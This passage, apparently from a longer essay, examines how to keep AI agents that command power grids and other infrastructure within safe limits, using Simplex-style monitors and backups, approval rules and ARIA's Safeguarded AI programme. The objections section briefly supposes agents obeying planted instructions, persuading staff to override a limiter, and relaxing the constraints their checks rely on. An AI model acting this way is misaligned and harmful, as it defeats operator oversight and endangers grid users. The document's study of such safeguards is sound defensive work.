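The theory distinguishes states within limits from recoverable states. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), the backup can keep a system within limits indefinitely from any recoverable state. The N-1 criterion also selects a subset of the states within limits, those in which the grid would stay safe if it lost a piece of equipment. An approval rule for an AI agent needs to require both properties, so $E$ contains only states from which someone or something other than the agent can restore normal limits.

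Simplex designers usually switch to the backup early, in case conditions worsen before the monitor's next check. Suppose line 1-3 is out, the monitor checks once a minute, and the local generator's output can fall by 2 MW in that time. The backup has to take over at 52 MW, because at 51 MW the output could drop to 49 MW before the next check. A rule that tests each command in advance doesn't need this margin for the agent's own commands, but it still needs one for changes that nobody commanded, such as rising demand.

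Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the backup. The traditional view is that the backup, the monitor and the switch need the strictest verification because the main controller has so little. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands still prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft. For a single generator, the traditional approach seems better, since a backup that only has to hold the output above a limit, without saving money or planning ahead, is simple enough to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup doesn't need all the main controller's abilities.

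*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) applies the idea to a learned controller that adjusts power stations. Software first uses linear factors to predict the flow on each line after the proposed action. It then simulates the frequency and rejects the action if the frequency would fall low enough to disconnect customers. After a rejection, ordinary automatic generation control takes over. The paper argues that performance can therefore be no worse than under current industry practice, but this holds only if the learned controller has not already used up the grid's margin. Neither test includes the loss of a line, so the ordinary controller could take over a grid that a single failure would overload.

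### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, under David Dalrymple, to provide stronger guarantees. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes the plan for power grids. Engineers would translate requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI system would then produce a specialised controller and a mathematical proof that the controller stays within those bounds. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller, and monitors would later check that the real grid still matched the proof's assumptions.

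Such a proof depends on the model of the grid, as an approval rule does. A proof that the voltage stays below 435 kilovolts would not have helped in Spain if the model assumed that solar plants stay connected up to that level.

The programme has since moved away from grids. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he concluded that they would soon acquire many of the needed skills without ARIA's help. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also let the first round of projects on physical systems finish, but dropped a planned second round and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example of a new target was a proven firewall for the internet connections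 of power grids and water systems. The firewall would protect the path by which commands reach equipment, but it wouldn't test whether a command is safe for the grid.

One of the first-round projects, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, dealt with grids. It was due to run from February 2025 to May 2026 and aimed to build test problems and software for learned controllers that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. According to the project's description, the lack of safety guarantees keeps system operators from adopting such controllers.

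Grids remain a possible later application. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026 by its new director, Ammann, describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and a certificate for their combined behaviour. This is the Simplex architecture with a proof for the whole system. Ammann also suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, much like the comparison of $V(u)$ with $V(0)$. The programme ends in late 2027, and in December 2026 ARIA was inviting proposals only for security-critical software.

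### Objections to the rule

Engineers have decades of records on how lines and transformers fail, but no comparable list exists for AI agents. Drawing on their work with safety-critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that failures of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that missed a hazard, not from errors in checking the software against those requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. For AI, they think it may be difficult to list enough worst-case events.

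The approval rule partly avoids this difficulty because it lists effects rather than causes. An agent may misread a message, obey an instruction planted in a document or pursue the wrong goal, but the generator's output is still between zero and its maximum. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar approach, in which engineers define a region of safe operation and a simple, well-verified guard keeps the system inside it. A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, uses a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow instead of a detailed model of the core.

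The reply fails if the agent can do harm in other ways, such as editing maintenance plans or persuading staff to override the limiter. The agent should therefore have access only to the tools its task requires. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends this restriction and separate authorisation for high-impact actions. It also notes that systematic security tests of power-system agents are largely missing.

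A broader argument against applying reliability engineering to AI is that engineers must know what a system should do in every situation that matters. Nobody could write that down for an agent with an open-ended task, such as building up a company. Specifying only what the agent must not do works for the local generator, whose limit is a single inequality, but even a rule such as "don't break the law" is too vague to test in every situation. The approval rule therefore suits agents with narrow authority over equipment, and its success with them would not be evidence that more general agents are safe.

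The second difficulty is that an agent's errors can cluster in rare conditions rather than occur at random, and an attacker can provoke them. The worst-command test accounts for such errors because it doesn't depend on an error rate. It still relies on the checker's data, though. Xia found that independent meter readings protected a checker against false data while rejecting far fewer safe requests than wider safety margins did.

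Zhang and colleagues predict that an agent faced with an unsolvable planning problem may relax one of the constraints, and that the check will then use the relaxed problem as its baseline. The checker must therefore take its limits from a source the agent can't edit. They also argue that operators should expand an agent's authority only on evidence from rare conditions, because months of quiet operation show little about how it behaves in a crisis. Operators would have to repeat the assessment whenever the agent's memory or tools changed.

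The checks also take time, but probably not too much. A conventional solver needs three seconds for 200 contingencies, and the five agent failures add almost nothing to that. Testing every contingency together with every agent failure takes 1,206 simulations, or 18 seconds. For faster decisions, the operator can rely on the limiter and on actions tested in advance.

Lost capacity can cost more. Suppose local power costs £30 per megawatt-hour more than power from bus 1. Under corrective security, the generator could run at 30 MW instead of 50, saving £600 an hour, but only if something raises its output after a line fails. If that depends on the agent, the rule forbids the cut because the agent may have stopped. If a fixed controller takes over the generator as soon as a line fails and can add 20 MW within 15 minutes, the rule allows the cut, so a good fallback also saves money.

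The last objection is that human reviewers may stop looking closely. If one command in 1,000 is unsafe, a person who reviews them all will see 999 safe ones for every unsafe one. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in safety reviews. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, points out that highly reliable organisations treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. He would not allow AI in high-risk settings where the people around it cannot work that reliably.

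Software should therefore do the routine checks, and people should see only the commands that need their judgement. The operator can measure how closely they pay attention by occasionally inserting a known unsafe command that the limiter would block even if they approved it. People also lose the skill to run the grid without the agent. Zhang and colleagues propose regular drills in which the operator disconnects the agent and measures whether staff can take over in time. If they can't, the operator should reduce the agent's authority, because the fallback no longer works as the rule assumes.

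### Water, gas, rail and telecoms

Ammann lists water treatment, rail signalling and telecoms networks among the possible later uses of ARIA's tools. The approval rule could work in such systems, and in gas networks, if they meet four conditions.

The operator needs a model that predicts the effect of a command well enough to trust. This is realistic for the flow of water or gas through pipes, as long as the records of valves and pipes are correct. But the model has to cover every relevant limit. A water company that simulated only pressure would approve a command that kept the pressure steady but added far too much chlorine.

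Operators must also be able to list the important failures. Failures of pumps, compressors, sections of track and cables are as easy to list as failures of power lines. Telecoms failures are harder to list because much of the equipment runs the same software, so one faulty update can disable thousands of devices. The list must therefore include the failure of each software version, as it would for the wind farms in South Australia.

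The system needs spare capacity to survive even one failure. In water and gas networks, some of this is storage. Suppose a town uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour and has a tank holding 300 cubic metres and two pumps, each able to deliver 80 cubic metres an hour. If one pump fails, the tank can cover the shortfall for 15 hours. If an agent stops both pumps, the tank lasts three hours, so the agent may have authority over both only if staff or a fixed controller can restart them within that time. A busy single-track railway has no such reserve, so one blocked section stops the service whether or not an agent is involved. The operator can therefore apply the rule to safety but not to punctuality.

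Finally, there must be time to restore the spare capacity before the next failure. A railway can gain that time by stopping its trains, provided that none stops somewhere dangerous, such as a burning tunnel. Gas stored in the pipes can give operators hours to respond to a failed compressor. But if the pressure falls too low, workers may have to visit every customer before restoring the supply, so the limit on the agent must keep the pressure well above that level. Telecoms equipment can reroute traffic in a fraction of a second, but engineers often repair it over the same network. If an agent could cut off their access, the fallback would need a separate connection.
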